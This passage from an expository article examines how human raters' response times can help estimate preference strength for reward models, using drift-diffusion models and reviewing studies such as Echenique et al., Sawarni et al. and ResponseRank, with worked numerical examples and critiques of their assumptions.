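| Picks the better answer | 88% | 88% |
| Mean time in seconds | 0.76 | 3.05 |

To recover m and a from such data, we score each pick of A as 1 and each pick of B as −1. The average score is tanh(am), and dividing it by the mean time gives m/a. The log-odds of picking A are 2am. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that these two results together determine m and a. For the careful rater, m/a is 0.76/3.05 = 0.25 and am is 1, so m is 0.5 and a is 2. With enough repeated answers, this works for each pair separately, so β could vary freely from question to question.

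We still set the amount of noise by convention. If the noise had a standard deviation of s instead of 1, multiplying m, a and s by the same number would change neither the choices nor the times. Ana and Ben gave the same answers although Ben's reward gaps were twice Ana's and his β was half hers. They would also take equally long if his noise and barrier were also twice hers. We can therefore use response times to separate strength of preference from caution only if we assume that raters have equally noisy impressions.

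The model also assumes that the barriers stay constant while a rater decides, which implies that wrong picks on a given pair take as long on average as right ones. Real errors are often slower, though on hard tasks they are often faster. Fast errors can arise if the starting evidence varies around zero. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average score divided by the mean time still equals m/a in that case. But the log-odds are no longer exactly 2am, so the simple split into m and a is only approximate.

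### What a recorded time adds

For a choice z (1 or −1) made in t seconds, the part of the likelihood that depends on the gap is

$$\exp\!\left(a\,z\,m-\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 t\right)$$

This is highest at m = az/t. If a is 1, a pick of A fits best with a gap of 0.5 when it takes two seconds, and with a gap of 2 when it takes half a second. Without the time, a larger gap always fits a single pick better. Response times can therefore keep the reward scale finite even when a large network orders every training pair as its rater did.

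The next table shows how many untimed choices give as much information about the gap as 100 timed ones, if the barrier is known and the response times include only the time spent deciding.

| Raters pick the better answer | Untimed choices equal to 100 timed ones |
|---|---|
| 73% | 118 |
| 88% | 181 |
| 98% | 682 |
| 99.75% | 3,360 |

Times help most with strong preferences, where nearly everyone picks the same answer but people still decide faster when the gap is larger.

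Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the estimated gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n timed choices. Ordinary logistic regression on choices has the same rate, so response times help by reducing the constant that multiplies 1/n. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows how large this reduction can be when the reward is a weighted sum of features. As the rewards get larger, the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially if only choices are used, but linearly if response times are used too.

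### Times from real people

Echenique and colleagues tested their estimator on an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The average error rate was 6.3% when the model used response times and 7.5% when it didn't, a difference of about half a choice per person. For almost 90% of people, using response times raised the estimated value of delayed money.

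They also report that 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, and take this to show that the predictions are accurate. By a rough calculation, only about 75% to 85% of times should fall in that range under the drift-diffusion model, so the real times varied less than the fitted model predicted. This may be because the model doesn't include a separate time for reading the options. If part of each recorded time is constant, fitting the model without that constant gives a barrier that is too high and predicted times that vary too much.

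*Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* inferred how people discount delayed money using only how long they took to choose, since choices between nearly equal options should take longest. The resulting discount rates were nearly identical to those inferred from the choices themselves.

Neither of these tests compares careful people with careless ones. Wang and Zaman (2016) came closer in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*. They ran polls in which people compared five items, such as films or mathematicians, two at a time. A researcher supervised 42 students, while 164 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered without supervision.

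| | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share picking the less popular item | 21% | 30% |
| Mean time in seconds | 3.18 | 2.11 |
| Correlation of that share with mean time | 0.74 | 0.35 |

The online workers' choices were closer to random and faster. Weaker preferences would have made them slower, so a lower barrier is the more natural explanation. Disagreement about films could also bring the pick rates closer to even, but it wouldn't explain the speed.

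The share of the difference due to caution depends on how long people took to recognise the items. As a rough check, we can treat each group's averages as coming from one rater and one pair. If people spent all the time deciding, the students have a gap of 0.35 and a barrier of 1.9, and the online workers have a gap of 0.28 and a barrier of 1.5. If they spent one second recognising the items, the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.42 for the students and 0.39 for the online workers, and the barriers are 1.6 and 1.1. Wang and Zaman's model includes a separate recognition time for this reason.

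### Preferences without a noise curve

The drift-diffusion model still assumes a particular kind of noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal which option is better on average without that assumption. They assume only that a person decides faster when the difference she perceives at that moment is larger. A is then at least as good as B on average if, for every possible time limit, the choices she makes within that limit include at least as many for A as for B.

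In one of their examples, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies from day to day. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but her average utility is slightly higher for the gamble because she strongly prefers it on the days when she prefers it. Anyone who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly rank the certain payment first. When response times are included, the gamble leads among the fastest choices and the certain payment leads overall. Since neither leads at every deadline, the method gives no ranking.

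The same logic applies to raters who disagree. In the earlier example of distortion, 32% of users preferred A by 1 and the other 68% preferred B by 0.1. With β = 10, their votes split almost evenly. This β corresponds to a barrier of 5, so users who preferred A would take 5 seconds to decide on average, and those who preferred B would take 23. A would lead whatever the deadline, correctly indicating that it has the higher average utility.

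The condition gives only an ordering, not the size of the average gap. Dividing the average score by the mean time doesn't give the size either, because slow raters dominate the total time. In this population, the estimate is 0.002, while the true average gap is 0.25. To address this problem, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater a separate drift and aims to estimate the average drift from choices and times.

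*Time Will Tell* is a theoretical paper, but its main condition is easy to check on real data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this condition finds the right ranking whenever the drift-diffusion model generated the data, even if the model's barriers fall as the rater runs out of patience.

### Reading, interruptions and speed

Choosing between two films takes seconds, but comparing two answers from a language model can take minutes, most of them spent reading. If reading time is counted as deciding time, the same preference looks weaker when the answers are longer. Suppose the quick rater needs ten seconds to read a pair, and a developer treats the whole 10.76 seconds as deciding. The fit then gives a barrier of 3.8 and a gap of 0.27, when both should be 1. With one second of reading, the fitted gap would be 0.66.

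Interruptions have a similar effect. With a known barrier, the estimated gap is the barrier times the sum of the scores, divided by the total time. The careful rater makes twenty choices in about a minute. If she answers a one-minute phone call during one of them, her estimated gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Raters also differ in speed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes everyone's barriers at ±½, which sets β to 1. This would estimate the quick rater's true gap of 1 as 0.5 and the careful rater's true gap of 0.5 as 0.125. The careful rater's preference would then look a quarter as strong as the quick rater's, when it is actually half as strong. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by fitting each person separately, but that takes many answers per person.

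Sawarni and colleagues address a different source of error. A simple way to learn the gap r for each pair is to make r times the predicted mean time match the average score. But a network has to predict that mean time, and if its prediction is 20% too high, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.83. With a barrier of 1, they use this loss instead:

$$\big(Y-(T-\hat t)\,\hat r_0-r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

Here Y is the score of the choice, T is the recorded decision time, t̂ is the predicted mean time and r̂₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for instance from a Bradley-Terry fit. The middle term uses the recorded times to correct the prediction. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in t̂ and r̂₀, so a first estimate that is 10% off gives a gap of 0.98.

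All the response times in their experiments were simulated. For a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model produced both choices and times. The corrected loss had lower error and regret than the alternatives. In another test, with 2,000 pairs and an unknown barrier of 2.5, regret was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with the simple use of times and 0.309 with the corrected loss, so most of the improvement came from adding response times rather than from the correction. Since the simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly, these results don't show how well the method works with real raters.

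Sawarni and colleagues also claim that a small error in the assumed reading time has only a higher-order effect on the reward, but this appears to be a mistake. If the developer subtracts 0.1 seconds too little, the recorded times and the predicted mean are both 0.1 seconds too long. Their difference doesn't change, so the middle term corrects nothing, and the gap is 0.76/0.86 = 0.88. An error of 0.2 seconds gives 0.79, so the distortion grows almost in proportion to the error. To prove some of their error bounds, they also cap each recorded time at a large value. In practice, this would limit the damage from a phone call but not from slow reading.

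### Ranking the times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give up on modelling the times and use only their order. They group comparisons that should have similar reading times and speeds, for example those by one annotator, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. Training then favours rewards that give faster choices larger gaps. For a group of two, with gap g₁ for the faster choice and g₂ for the slower, the likelihood is

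$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}$$

The formula gives 0.49 with gaps of 2 and 1, and 0.22 with the gaps swapped. The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, so the formula also penalises getting a choice backwards. For a group of one, only the second factor remains, which is σ(g₂), the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood.

When response times are ranked, a phone call moves one comparison to the bottom of its group, however long the call lasts. A careful annotator's slowness doesn't matter either, because her times are ranked only against each other. But ranks have no unit, so they can't be used to measure anyone's barrier, and a network that fits every ranking can still lower the loss by scaling up all the rewards. A careless click after half a second is also ranked at the top, as if it were the annotator's strongest preference.

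In simulations where each group had its own response speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed much of the gain. A method that predicted response times from reward gaps without allowing for differences in speed did worse than Bradley-Terry.

The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judging each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by annotator and by text length, and trained 30 models per method. Ranking by response time performed poorly. They suggest that the annotation form caused this, because the recorded time also included rating the strength of the preference, judging separate qualities and giving reasons.

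Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which wasn't significant. But measuring agreement requires several choices per pair, and response times would be useful because they require only one. A fairer test of response times would use a form that asks only for the choice and separately records when the annotator reaches the end of the second answer. Even then, annotators would do some of their deciding while reading.
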